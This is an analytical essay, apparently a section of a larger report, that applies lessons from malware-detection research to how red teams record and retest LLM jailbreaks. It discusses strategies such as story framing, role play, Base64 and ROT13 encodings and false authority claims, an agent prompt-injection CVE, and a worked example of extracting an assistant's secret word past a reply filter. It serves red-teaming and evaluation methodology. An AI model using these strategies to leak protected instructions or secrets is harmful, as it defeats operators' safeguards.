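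A malware family is a group of programs that analysts believe have a common origin, usually because they share code. The nearest equivalent for prompts is a group like the "Do Anything Now" prompts, which users copied from one another and modified. None of the three levels of description for prompts corresponds exactly to a malware family.

### How long hashes last

Verizon's 2016 report on data breaches found that 99 percent of malware hashes appeared for 58 seconds or less, according to Palo Alto Networks, a security company that supplied data on more than 2.7 million malware samples. Palo Alto Networks' *2015 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR)* quotes the 2015 edition's finding that 70 to 90 percent of samples were unique to a single organisation.

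The 58 seconds mainly reflect how rarely attackers reuse a file. If a hash turns up once and never again, the time between its first and last appearance is zero. The figure therefore doesn't show how long a hash stays useful when attackers do reuse the file.

*Learning When to Say Goodbye* (Tostes, Ventura and colleagues, 2023) measured this at a company with more than 300,000 employees. The company had a list of about 14 million indicators, such as hashes, internet addresses and domain names that others had linked to attacks. Only 5,789 of them, or 0.04 percent, ever appeared in its own data from 2018 to 2020. Those that did appear could remain relevant for a long time. For most types of indicator, roughly 70 percent first appeared soon after someone created the record, but the rest first appeared at times spread over the whole period, some more than a year later.

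How long to keep an indicator depends on what it costs to watch for it and what it costs to miss it:

total cost = daily cost per indicator × days of monitoring + cost per miss × missed sightings

The calculation adds up the days of monitoring for every indicator, including the vast majority that never appear. If missing one sighting costs 10,000 times as much as monitoring one indicator for a day, the total cost is lowest when the company drops an indicator after 248 days without a sighting. If a miss costs less than 2,152 times as much, monitoring any of the indicators wastes money. If it costs more than about 10.5 million times as much, the company should keep them all for the full two years.

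Byte signatures were not among the eleven types of indicator in these data. A signature lasts at least as long as the hash of any file it matches, because both detect that file. The signature also keeps matching new versions of the malware until the author happens to change the bytes in the pattern.

### The Pyramid of Pain

Bianco wrote his post after the security company Mandiant published a detailed report on a hacking group. Defenders discussed the group's domain names but paid little attention to how its more than 40 tools behaved. Bianco thought this was a mistake, and ranked indicators by how much trouble an attacker has when defenders block them.

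File hashes are at the bottom of the pyramid, followed by internet addresses and domain names. The next level is traces that an attack leaves on a network or computer, such as an unusual name that a tool sends when it contacts a website. Above that is the level for the attacker's tools, where Bianco put byte signatures and fuzzy hashes that can find moderately altered files. The top level is tactics, techniques and procedures, meaning how the attacker works.

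*Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* (2026) estimates how long an attacker needs to evade detection at some of these levels. An attacker can get around a blocked hash in under an hour by recompiling the program, and around a blocked address in a day or two by renting a new server. Redesigning the whole operation can take months. These times are not measurements, but their order of magnitude is plausible.

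Bianco's pyramid ranks descriptions by how hard they are to evade, not by how long they last. Tostes and colleagues found that hashes tend to last longer than internet addresses, although Bianco ranked hashes lower. A hash always identifies the same file, while an address can pass to an innocent user. Bianco also called hashes the most accurate indicators, so a description can be easy to evade and still be right every time it matches.

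*Introduction to IOC Pivoting, and the Pyramid of Pain* accepts the pyramid's ranking but objects that many researchers now dismiss hashes, addresses and domains as worthless, when these can help them find out more about an attacker. Old attack strings have a similar use, since a search that started from a string found for an earlier checkpoint broke models that a search from scratch could not.

### Scoring how hard a detection is to evade

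MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of the techniques that attackers use. In 2023 its Center for Threat-Informed Defense released a method for scoring detections. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) presents the method as a development of Bianco's idea. *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* (Center for Threat-Informed Defense, 2025) has five levels.

| Level | What the detection relies on |
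|---|---|
| 1 | Short-lived values, such as a file hash |
| 2 | Features of a tool that the attacker brings |
| 3 | Features of a tool that is already on the system |
| 4 | Features shared by some ways of carrying out a technique |
| 5 | Features that the technique itself requires |

A second scale covers where the data come from, because an attacker can tamper with some records more easily than with others.

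Most detections combine several features, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Combining Observables* gives rules for scoring them. If R is the level of a feature, then

R(A and B) = min(R(A), R(B))

R(A or B) = max(R(A), R(B))

A detection that requires two features fails if the attacker avoids either one, so it is only as robust as the weaker feature. If either feature is enough to trigger the detection, the attacker has to avoid both. Two level 4 features count as level 5 if together they cover every way of carrying out the technique.

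The same reasoning applies to a jailbreak that needs several parts to work. If it needs both a persona and an encoding, a new model can stop it by resisting either one, so a record of that combination stays predictive only while both parts still work. A record of several alternatives remains useful until all of them fail. Testers first need to know which parts are necessary, because a record that lists unnecessary parts as essential is narrower than it has to be. In FAR.AI's tests, some parts added nothing or made attacks less successful.

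The newest version of MITRE's method adds a level between the technique and the exact procedure. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) calls it an "implementation", a behaviourally distinct way of carrying out a technique. An attacker who wants Windows to run a program at a set time can use a command-line tool, a script or a direct change to the registry. These are the same technique, but they leave different traces. If a technique has eight known implementations and a company's rules detect two, the company's coverage of that technique is 2/8, even if a chart of covered techniques would have marked it as covered.

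Prompts could be described at a similar level. "Use an encoding" would be a technique, and Base64 and ROT13, which had very different success rates on the same models, would be implementations of it. However, a count such as 2/8 treats all implementations alike, even though the two that a company detects might account for nearly all real attacks or almost none.

Feffer also separates robustness, which is how hard a signal is to evade, from precision, which is how well it distinguishes attacks from normal activity. If an attack requires an action that ordinary users also perform often, an alarm based on that action would be robust but nearly useless, like the advice to "phrase the request differently".

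### How MaMaDroid describes an app

MITRE's scores are expert judgements about what attackers can change. *MaMaDroid* (Onwuzurike, Mariconti and colleagues, 2017) instead tested descriptions of different breadth on real malware from several years. The paper presents a detector of the same name for malicious Android apps. Apps call functions that Android provides, for example to read a file or send a message. Google changes these functions in new Android releases, and malware authors change which ones they use, so a detector that relies on particular calls needs frequent retraining.

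MaMaDroid first works out which functions in an app can call which others, without running the app. It then follows the possible paths from each starting point and records the order of the calls. The apps in the study contained more than 10 million different calls, so MaMaDroid replaces each one with a more general name. Android's functions belong to classes, classes belong to packages, and the first part of a package's name is its root. The table shows what happens to one call, getMessage().

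| Level | Name that replaces the call | Possible names | Possible transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | java.lang.Throwable | 5,973 | 35,676,729 |
| Package | java.lang | 340 | 115,600 |
| Root | java | 11 | 121 |

Each level includes two catch-all names, one for functions that the app's developer wrote and one for functions with disguised names. Onwuzurike and colleagues call the root a "family", meaning the broad part of the software a call belongs to, not a malware family.

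The next step turns the order of calls into probabilities. If O_jk is the number of times that name *k* comes directly after name *j*, the probability of that transition is

P_jk = O_jk / Σᵢ O_ji

Suppose an app's calls to java are followed by another java call 30 times and by an android call 10 times. The transition probabilities are then 0.75 and 0.25. These probabilities define a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next name depends only on the current one. MaMaDroid describes each app by all its transition probabilities, and a standard machine-learning classifier learns which sets of probabilities are typical of malware.

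The order of calls matters because malware and ordinary apps may use the same functions differently. Any app with permission to record sound can call Android's recorder, but malware may call it only after checking which apps are running, which lets it record conversations. General names can hide this difference. The check and the recorder call both belong to the root "android", so the suspicious sequence appears as one android call after another.

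Classes, by contrast, produced nearly 36 million transitions, which were too many to handle, so the researchers grouped classes that often appear together into 400 clusters. The class level is therefore less detailed than it would be if it tracked individual classes.

### Which level lasted longest

Onwuzurike and colleagues used 35,493 malicious apps from 2010 to 2016 and 8,447 benign ones. They measured accuracy with the F-measure:

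F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged apps that are malware, and recall is the share of malware that the detector flags. The F-measure is 1 for a perfect detector and falls if precision or recall is low.

MaMaDroid's average F-measure was 0.87 on malware one year newer than its training data and 0.75 on malware two years newer. DroidAPIMiner, an earlier detector based on how often malware uses particular raw calls, scored 0.46 and 0.42. A version of MaMaDroid that counted how often general names occurred but ignored their order scored 0.81 and 0.76. So most of the improvement over raw calls appears to come from using general names, with little coming from the order of calls.

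The table lists the results by level. The figures for packages in sequence on newer malware are averages of the separate results the paper reports.

| Description | Same year | One year newer | Two years newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw calls, frequency | 0.32–0.92 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Packages, frequency | 0.53–0.89 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Classes, sequence | 0.92–0.99 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Packages, sequence | 0.92–0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
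| Roots, sequence | 0.88–0.98 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

On malware from the same year, classes did almost no better than packages, with an average gain of 0.0012, and roots did slightly worse than both. After two years the order had reversed, and the eleven roots were the best of the three sequence models. Their lead over classes was large, but their lead over packages is uncertain because Onwuzurike and colleagues describe the two as not significantly different.

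When the researchers reversed the test, training MaMaDroid on recent malware and testing it on malware two years older, the more detailed descriptions scored higher: 0.99 for classes, 0.97 for packages and 0.95 for roots. A detailed description fits known attacks better, and its disadvantage appears only in tests on later malware. Red-teamers face a similar temptation to prefer the most detailed record of a jailbreak, because it also fits last year's results best.

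The advantage over raw calls is partly misleading. DroidAPIMiner averaged about 0.56 on malware from the same year, so much of the gap existed before any time had passed. It also used a different type of classifier. The fairest comparison uses the 2014 training set, the only one on which both detectors started well. Over two years, DroidAPIMiner fell 29 percent, from 0.92 to 0.65, and MaMaDroid fell 16 percent, from 0.99 to 0.83. General names aged more slowly there, but the difference is much smaller than one would infer from the averages of 0.75 and 0.42.

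The training year also mattered more than the level of description. A detector using package sequences scored 0.36 on 2015 malware when trained on 2013 malware, but about 0.8 on 2016 malware when trained on 2014 malware. Adding or dropping one pair of training and test years can therefore change an average over a few pairs a lot. The first version of the study, *MAMADROID* (Mariconti, Onwuzurike and colleagues, 2016), reported 0.73 after two years instead of 0.75.

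A more serious problem is that these tests took the benign apps for training and testing from the same collection, so only the malware got older. MaMaDroid's precision stayed high over the years while its recall fell, as would be expected if the detector was never tested on unfamiliar benign apps. The shared collection may also explain why the frequency version often did better on malware from other years than on malware from the year it was trained on.

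### What happened under realistic conditions

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, argued that tests of malware detectors routinely make them look too good. They proposed three conditions for a realistic test:

- All the training apps are older than all the test apps.
- The malicious and benign apps in each test period come from that same period. Otherwise, the detector can learn to tell old apps from new ones.
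- The share of malware in the test is close to its share in the real world, which they put at about 10 percent for Android.

MaMaDroid's best published F1 score, 0.99, came from a test in which 86 percent of the apps were malware. A detector that called every app malicious would have scored 0.92 on that test, because its precision would be 0.86 and its recall 1. If 10 percent of the apps were malware, the same detector would score 0.18.

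The researchers collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016 and tested MaMaDroid alongside DREBIN, which looks for many specific features. In the random splits below, they shuffled apps from all three years and tested each tenth after training on the rest. In the time-ordered splits, they trained on 2014 and tested on 2015 and 2016.

| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, 90% malware | 0.98 | 0.97 |
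| Time-ordered split, 90% malware | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Random split, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Time-ordered split, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 |

An unrealistic mix of apps, 90 percent of them malware, almost completely hid the decline in MaMaDroid's performance over time. With a realistic share of malware, its F-measure fell from 0.83 to 0.32 on apps from later years.

Pendlebury and colleagues also proposed a single number for how well a detector holds up, the area under time (AUT):

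AUT(*f*, *N*) = 1/(*N* − 1) × Σₖ [*f*(*x*ₖ₊₁) + *f*(*x*ₖ)] / 2

Here *f*(*x*ₖ) is the detector's score, such as its F-measure, in test period *k*. The sum runs over the *N* − 1 pairs of neighbouring periods, so AUT is close to a simple average over time. Over 24 months, AUT was 0.58 for DREBIN, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a neural network that used the same features as DREBIN. DREBIN did better than the neural network for the first few months but worse over the whole period, so someone relying on a short test would have chosen the detector with the lower AUT.

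These results count against the idea that a more abstract description always lasts longer. MaMaDroid had the highest published score of the three and was designed to age slowly, but the other two detectors, which use more specific features, did much better in the new test. However, the detectors differ in many ways besides how abstract their features are. Pendlebury and colleagues also didn't repeat the comparison between classes, packages and roots, so roots may still outlast classes within MaMaDroid. The new test does show that 0.87 and 0.75 are not the accuracy a user could expect in practice.

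The same mistakes can occur in jailbreak studies. If many prompts share a template and a study splits them at random, nearly every template in the test set will also appear in the training set. A test set made up mostly of jailbreaks also understates false alarms, which matter a great deal when almost all real users are harmless.

The extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that malware classifiers may perform inconsistently over time even with regular retraining. The jailbreak detector that Piet and colleagues retrained every week did better, but over only ten months and mostly on variants of familiar templates.

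### Who decides what family a program belongs to

Many detectors also try to name the malware family. No central authority sets these names. Each antivirus company assigns its own, through its analysts or automated systems. A label may combine the type of malware, the platform, a family name and a variant. Two companies can use different names for the same family, or give a program only a general label such as "trojan".

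AVClass, an open-source tool, reconciles the labels that antivirus companies give the same file. It splits each label into words, removes general ones, merges names listed as aliases and picks the family name that the most products gave. If four products call a file Alpha, three call it Beta and two call it Gamma, AVClass picks Alpha. If Beta and Gamma are listed as aliases, their combined family has five votes to Alpha's four, so AVClass picks that family instead. The result depends on the list of aliases, and agreement between products is weaker evidence than it seems if some companies copy each other's labels.

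Antivirus companies disagree even about whether an app is malicious. Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as benign if no antivirus product flagged it and as malware if at least four did. They left out the apps in between, which were about 13 percent of the archive they used. Their test is therefore probably easier than real use, where a detector has to judge the doubtful apps too. They also cite evidence that antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle.

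Wrong labels can make a detector look worse than it is. Onwuzurike and colleagues checked 114 apps labeled malicious that MaMaDroid had missed. No antivirus product flagged 18 percent of them, so these were probably harmless apps in the wrong collection. Another 45 percent were adware, which shows unwanted advertising but does nothing clearly malicious. Malware labels serve the same purpose as a judge's verdicts in a jailbreak test and have similar errors.

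A classifier that can only choose between known families will also mislabel samples from new ones. The usual remedy is to have it label a sample "unknown" when no family fits well enough. A stricter threshold catches more samples from new families, but it also rejects more of the unusual members of known families.

Researchers disagree about how much this affects detectors that only separate malware from benign apps. Onwuzurike and colleagues believe MaMaDroid's performance over time doesn't depend on which families are in the data, because it never tries to name them. Pendlebury and colleagues point out that a single member of a family in the training data can be enough to recognise many others. A random split puts members of almost every family in the training data, while a time-ordered split leaves the newest families out. MaMaDroid's fall from 0.83 to 0.32 is consistent with Pendlebury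 and colleagues' view, but known families and Android also changed over those years. Separating these causes would require removing whole families from the training data while keeping the period the same.

### What a prompt doesn't have to keep

Disguising a malicious program's code doesn't change what the program must do. One that steals text messages, for example, still has to read them and send them somewhere. Malware authors also reuse code, which leaves common traces in the members of a family. These two facts help to explain why a description of behaviour can be used to recognise programs that nobody has seen before.

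A prompt has fewer constraints than malware because it only has to change what the model does, and two prompts that use the same strategy may have no words in common. Prompts do share text when people copy them, as with the 63 nearly identical attacks that one participant wrote for the 2026 injection contest. The comparison with malware families works well for such templates but poorly for prompts that people write independently.

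The constraint on malware is more like the constraint on a model's reply than any constraint on the prompt. A filter that checks replies or actions is therefore more like a behavioural malware detector than a prompt filter is.

The top level of Bianco's pyramid is also easier to change for someone attacking a language model. Changing how a hacking operation works may take months, but switching from a story to a false claim of authority takes minutes. Even FAR.AI's random search easily found working combinations on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On models like these, blocking one strategy hinders an attacker little as long as others still work.

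### When the target changes

In malware detection, the attacks change while the detector stays the same until someone updates it, whereas retraining changes the target of a recorded attack. A string that exactly matches a recorded attack may therefore do nothing to the retrained model, even though a file that matches a malware hash is still a program that can do harm.

The two fields therefore measure different things when they ask whether a description *D* has lasted:

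recall = P(attack fits *D* | attack is new and successful)

ASR = P(attack succeeds on the new model | attack fits *D*)

A description can cover many successful attacks even when few of the attempts that fit it succeed. In the 2026 contest, the label for claiming a valid reason would have covered around half of the successful attacks, which is useful to someone building a detector. But nearly all the attempts that fit the label failed, and claiming a valid reason gave an attacker no real advantage over other approaches.

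The malware results therefore apply most directly to filters that must recognise next year's prompts, and are weaker evidence about whether last year's prompts will work on next year's model. MaMaDroid's roots lasted longer than its classes because malware authors and Google changed the details more often than the broad pattern of calls. But safety training can change a model's response to a broad pattern all at once, as it apparently did when Claude v1.3 learned to refuse harmful role play.

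A study of prompts could measure both kinds of change by using the design of the MaMaDroid tests, which pair each training year with each test year. Researchers would collect successful attacks from several periods, describe them at every level, and run all of them on models from several generations. Comparing the periods would show which descriptions still cover new attacks, and comparing the generations would show which old attacks still succeed.

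## How to record a red-team finding

A tester who gets the secret-word assistant to leak has to record the finding right away, but someone may look it up only after the model has changed. She could file it under the string, the prompt, the strategy or the suspected weakness. Her choice determines which other findings are listed beside it, and therefore what a later tester will think of trying.

### The argument for filing by strategy

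Findings should be indexed by strategy, with prompts and strings attached as evidence, each with a date and the model on which it worked, if three premises are right. The first is that narrower descriptions stop being predictive sooner. The second is that prompts that follow a strategy still do better than an undirected search with the same query budget. The third is that a strategy, unlike "phrase the request differently", is specific enough for a test to show that it has stopped working.

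The first premise is a reason not to file findings by string or prompt, and the other two are reasons not to use very broad headings. At present, the weakness a tester names is usually a guess about why a strategy works, so it belongs inside the record rather than in the heading. Filing by weakness would be attractive if testers could identify weaknesses reliably.

The first premise follows partly from logic, since a strategy can't fail completely while one of its prompts still works. But some templates outlive other strategies. Harmful role play became nearly useless against Claude v1.3 all at once, while one template from the 2025 contest lost only eight points between Gemini 1.5 Flash and its successor.

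However, these cases involve different attacks on different companies' models. The narrower description did worse in a closer comparison on GPT-3.5 after its November 2023 update. Changing a few words made the best "Do Anything Now" prompt much more effective, though the reworded versions were given more attempts. The premise holds as a tendency, which is enough for an index. Grouping related prompts under one heading also makes it easier to recognise when a strategy suddenly stops working. The tester marks one strategy as blocked, whereas with an index of individual prompts she might count dozens of separate repairs.

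### Whether strategies keep their lift

The second premise has the least evidence. In the 2026 injection contest, 24 of 27 strategies had almost the same success rate. In FAR.AI's tests, expert guidance raised the average success rate on every model, but neither random nor expert-guided combinations produced a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The large increases on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came from the supporting parts and how the expert combined them. A one-line note about the strategy would omit both. None of these tests measured how much a single strategy raised the success rate on a model and then on its successor.

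Most of these objections to the premise are sound, but nobody has shown that strings or templates keep their lift across model generations either. If records include lift, testers will be able to tell within a few releases whether a strategy deserves further testing. The FAR.AI results are also a reason to list the supporting parts next to the main strategy. Timm and colleagues recommend turning jailbreaks found by red teams into reusable templates for future tests. These templates suit regression tests, but testing the strategy also requires newly written prompts.

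### When annotators disagree

A test of a strategy means little if two people can't agree on which prompts belong to it. Agreement seems hard to reach, since GPT-5 missed most of the technique families that people had labelled, and antivirus companies disagree about what to call malware families. Dziemian and colleagues don't report how often two annotators would choose the same labels for the contest attempts.

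Researchers commonly measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two testers sort 40 prompts by whether the request comes inside a story. Each tester puts 20 prompts in each group, and they agree on 36. Observed agreement is 90 percent and chance agreement is 50 percent, so κ is 0.80.

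Timm and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.80, but it measures agreement on whether an attack succeeded, not on which strategy it used. Their procedure would also work for labelling strategies. Five red-teamers first labelled the same ten responses, discussed their disagreements and refined the instructions. They then labelled 600 responses, and a second person independently labelled a fifth of these.

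If kappa is low, the testers should rewrite the rule before drawing conclusions from a retest. The record is still useful, because anyone with the attached prompts can sort them again under a better rule. An index of exact prompts avoids disagreement over sorting, but it doesn't help a tester decide what to try once those prompts stop working.

### Why developers still need the exact input

A developer who hears only that "asking inside a story works" can't reproduce the fault, find out which layer failed or check a repair. This is a good reason to keep the exact input in every record, but the record can still be filed under a broader description of the fault.

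A record also needs more than the exact text. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, the access channel and the user's location, because the same model may reach people through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most of the 12 systems collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text.

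Even with all these details, a single rerun can mislead, as the failed reruns in the 2026 contest showed. A report should state how often the input worked in repeated attempts, so the developer knows how many tries a fair reproduction needs.

### What existing schemes record

In software security, each publicly disclosed vulnerability in a product gets a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. A separate list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which MITRE maintains, describes the kinds of mistake that lead to such vulnerabilities.

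GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page in a public vulnerability database, includes an August 2026 CVE record for Amazon's Strands Agents Tools. In versions before 0.8.5, a crafted prompt could make an AI agent run code without the required human approval. Upgrading removes the fault, which the record links to the CWE entry for prompt injection.

This format suits a program with numbered versions. According to Longpre and colleagues, it suits models less well because a model has no clear line between exploitable and not exploitable, users of a hosted model often can't see its version, and a fault may be impossible to reproduce after a repair. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, examined entries from 2021 to 2025 because it was unclear whether CVE could capture AI vulnerabilities adequately. According to CVE Board minutes, a working group is drafting guidance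 on when AI faults should get a CVE number, and it emphasises that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. CVE is well suited to recording a missing approval step, but not a finding such as "stories work on this model 30 percent of the time."

CWE is closer to the idea of a weakness, though its entries mostly describe mistakes in building a product, not causes inside a model. In April 2026, version 4.20 added MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a selection of 17 entries. Four are specific to AI, and the other 13 are general software mistakes that AI products often contain. CWE also grades entries by how specific they are. A "class" describes a weakness by one or two features (such as the behaviour or the resource involved), a "base" by two or three, and a "variant" by three to five.

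MITRE's *CWE-1427* classifies prompt injection as a base-level entry. It covers products that build prompts so that the model can't tell users' input from the developer's instructions. A story, an encoding and a false claim of authority could all fall under this entry when used on the secret-word assistant. A tester should therefore record the CWE number where it applies, but she can't use it to predict which approach will work next year. MITRE acknowledges that AI attacks are still hard to distinguish from the underlying weaknesses.

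The newest version, CWE 5.0, has two features that a list of strategies also needs. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), entries released since 28 October can list the dimensions on which they differ from related ones, and editors can mark two entries as overlapping. For example, Base64 and ROT13 differ in the code used but share a general approach, and "inside a story" overlaps with role play.

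Other schemes describe attackers' methods. MITRE ATLAS, a counterpart of ATT&CK for AI systems, catalogues tactics and techniques. NIST's 2025 taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goals and access, and it groups many hand-written jailbreaks under the two causes that Wei and colleagues proposed. Both give testers a shared vocabulary, but measuring an attack's success rate on a particular model takes a separate test.

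Microsoft's red-team ontology, published in 2025, comes closer to a full record. It divides a finding into the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact, which separates the technique from its supposed cause. To follow a finding through retraining, a tester would still have to add repeated measurements on later models.

Forms for reporting AI flaws vary widely in length. Longpre and colleagues counted seven fields in one of OpenAI's forms and 53 in the form for MITRE ATLAS. Their own form, FLARE-AI, requires six fields and offers up to 30, showing only the relevant ones. It produces a machine-readable report that the reporter can send to several developers and databases at once. This helps when an attack works on several companies' models, because recipients rarely pass reports on to competitors. But the form is designed around a single submission, and a finding needs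 an entry that testers keep updating.

MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has the plan closest to a strategy index. It intends to classify jailbreaks by mechanism, keep the classification stable over the years, and attach code that others can use to regenerate and check the attacks.

| Scheme | What one entry describes | Closest level |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | A vulnerability in certain versions of a product | One fault, with no fixed level of attack description |
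| CWE | A type of mistake in building products | Weakness, but in the product |
| MITRE ATLAS | A tactic or technique used against AI systems | Strategy or broader |
| NIST's taxonomy | A class of attack | Broader than most strategies |
| Microsoft's ontology | One finding, divided into five parts | Strategy and weakness |
| FLARE-AI | One flaw, with the systems it affects | Depends on what the reporter enters |
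| MLCommons | A mechanism with rerunnable attacks | Strategy with instances |

A strategy record can combine these schemes, using a CVE number for a fault in the surrounding software, a CWE number for the type of mistake, and an ATLAS technique for the general method.

### What the record has to preserve

Even an exact copy of a prompt may not preserve the method. According to *Paper2Skill* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later tester also needs to know what access the method requires, what context it assumes, the order of the steps, which details may vary and when to stop. For a conversation with several messages, the record must also state whether the later messages were fixed in advance or depended on the model's replies. Each claim in the record should cite its evidence.

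Settings belong in the record for the same reason. Timm and colleagues list the reasoning level at which they ran each model, because models that reason for longer are generally harder to jailbreak. They also publish the minimum score a response needed from each of three automated judges to count as a success. If a later tester lowered one of those thresholds, the success rate could rise without any change in the model.

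Some attempts have no verdict, for example because the judge can't decide or the service fails. Wu and colleagues therefore distinguish two rates:

success among planned attempts = successes / all planned attempts

success among judged attempts = successes / (successes + failures)

In one experiment, 1,490 of 1,960 planned tests succeeded, 271 failed and 199 had no verdict. The success rate was 76 percent of planned tests but 85 percent of those with a verdict. A tester who used the 76 percent rate for the old model and the 85 percent rate for the new one could report a rise that never happened.

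Small counts also need an interval. Timm and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which still gives a sensible answer when nothing succeeds. If *p* is the observed success rate in *n* independent attempts, then

interval = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. No successes in 100 attempts gives an interval from 0 to 3.7 percent, so the record shouldn't claim that the attack never works. If prompts share a template, the tester should count templates as well as prompts.

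Requirements like these are realistic outside a laboratory. Longpre and colleagues describe a public red-teaming event at the 2024 DEF CON hacking conference where participants had to prepare statistically valid reports and an independent panel settled disputes.

The retest history is the hardest part for outsiders to fill in, because they may lose access to a model or lack the money to test every release. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, propose publishing success rates by strategy family for every new model. This would give each record a new data point per release. The figures would be comparable only if the developer kept the budget, the judge and the way of writing prompts constant, or ran the old and new methods side by side when changing them.

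### A record for the secret-word assistant

The third tester can now turn the note about stories into a full record. In this invented example, the assistant runs on a model called M1. The tester prepares 100 copies of the assistant, each with a different secret word, so that the result doesn't depend on a single word. A program writes new story prompts from the description of the strategy, and another rewords the plain question without using any strategy.

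| Field | Entry after the first test |
|---|---|
| Strategy | The question comes inside a story. Overlaps with role play. |
| Agreement on the label | 36 of 40 prompts, κ = 0.80 |
| Suspected weakness | The model applies the secrecy rule less strictly to fiction. The recorded paragraph leaked 61 of 100 words, and the same paragraph without the story leaked 9. |
| Instances | The second tester's paragraph and all generated prompts, each with its date and result |
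| Conditions of use | One message in a new conversation. Genre and characters may vary, but the fictional setting may not. |
| Model and safeguards | M1, third version of the system prompt, no filter, default settings, reasoning off |
| Domain | Secrets that the operator gave the assistant. No other domain tested. |
| Query budget | One attempt and ten attempts per word, with a new wording each time |
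| Judge | A program reads the reply and guesses the word once, and code compares the guess with the secret. In a manual check of 50 failures, the program had missed two leaks. |
| Counts at ten attempts | Stories: 82 of 100 words (73–88%). Undirected search: 24 of 100 (17–33%). No unresolved cases. |
| Retest history | None yet |
| Prediction | On the next model as users meet it, lift at ten attempts will be at least 20 points. Confidence: 80 percent. |

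The judge makes a guess because a reply can give the word away without containing it, for instance by describing it. The ablation in the third row supports the suspected weakness but doesn't prove it, because a paragraph without a story is also shorter and more direct, and either change could have helped the model refuse.

The paragraph belongs in this record. The first tester's meaningless string doesn't follow a story, so it needs its own record under the search method that produced it.

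A prediction can only fail if the tester decides beforehand what counts as failure. In this example, the prediction holds if the whole 95 percent interval for lift is above 20 points and fails if the whole interval is below 20. If the interval includes 20, the result is undecided and the tester needs to test more words. She also has to write the prediction down before anyone tests the new model.

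### The record over three generations

The operator later replaces M1 with M2, which has new safety training and a new tokenizer. The operator then replaces M2 with M3 and adds a filter that blocks any reply containing the secret word. The tester repeats the test after each change, and on M3 she runs it with the filter on and off. There are 100 words, so each count is also a percentage. The intervals for lift are approximate and are calculated as if the two searches were independent samples.

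| Words leaked, out of 100 | M1 | M2 | M3, filter off | M3, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, first attempt | 30 | 18 | 16 | 1 |
| Undirected search, first attempt | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Stories, ten attempts | 82 | 64 | 57 | 9 |
| Undirected search, ten attempts | 24 | 15 | 14 | 4 |
| Lift at ten attempts | 58 (47 to 69) | 49 (37 to 61) | 43 (31 to 55) | 5 (−2 to 12) |
| Recorded paragraph, one attempt | 61 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
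| First tester's string, one attempt | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The prediction holds on M2 because the whole interval for lift is above 20 points. The string no longer works, possibly because the new tokenizer splits it differently. The paragraph's retention is 12/61, or 20 percent.

The paragraph was tried only once, so it should be compared with one attempt per story, not with ten stories. At one attempt each, the number of words leaked to new stories falls from 30 on M1 to 18 on M2, so 60 percent of the effect remains. The paragraph was twice as effective as a typical story on M1 but is less effective than a typical story on M2. The second tester had revised it on M1 until it worked, so some of its advantage probably depended on details of that model.

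The tester repeats the prediction for M3 with the same threshold and 80 percent confidence. This time the prediction fails, because with the filter on, lift is only 5 points and the whole interval is below 20. With the filter off, lift is 43 points, so M3 itself is still about as likely to reveal secrets in stories as M2 was.

She therefore writes "blocked by the reply filter on M3" and keeps the record open. Without a field for safeguards, she would probably have marked the strategy obsolete, and the operator might have moved the assistant to a service without the filter. The nine remaining leaks are also worth examining, because they got past a filter that searches for the exact word.

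The confidence figures allow someone to score the forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the prediction holds and 0 if it fails:

M2: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04

M3: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

The tester's two forecasts have an average score of 0.34, and lower is better. Always forecasting 50 percent would have scored 0.25, so the tester has done worse so far. Two forecasts are too few to judge anyone by, but a few hundred from many records would be informative. If testers also made forecasts for prompts and strings, the scores would show which level of description predicts best, and they might show that the argument for filing by strategy is wrong.

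The tester now makes two predictions for the next model. She gives an 80 percent chance that lift will be at least 20 points without a filter, and a 20 percent chance that it will be with the filter. If lift without a filter later falls below 10 points on two successive models, with intervals narrow enough to be sure, she could stop routine testing. She should still run a small check on each release, because persuasive prompts became effective again between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

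### What to publish, share or withhold

The secret-word record can be published in full because the secrets are worthless. Publishing a record of a working attack on a real agent requires more care, and the organisers of the 2026 contest released their data in tiers.

| Recipient | What the organisers released |
|---|---|
| The public | The evaluation software, high-level descriptions of the most widely working templates, and 95 successful attacks on Qwen that did not work on any closed model |
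| Companies that took part | All attacks on their own models and on open-weight models |
| The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The full dataset |
| Researchers who ask | An evaluation on the full benchmark |

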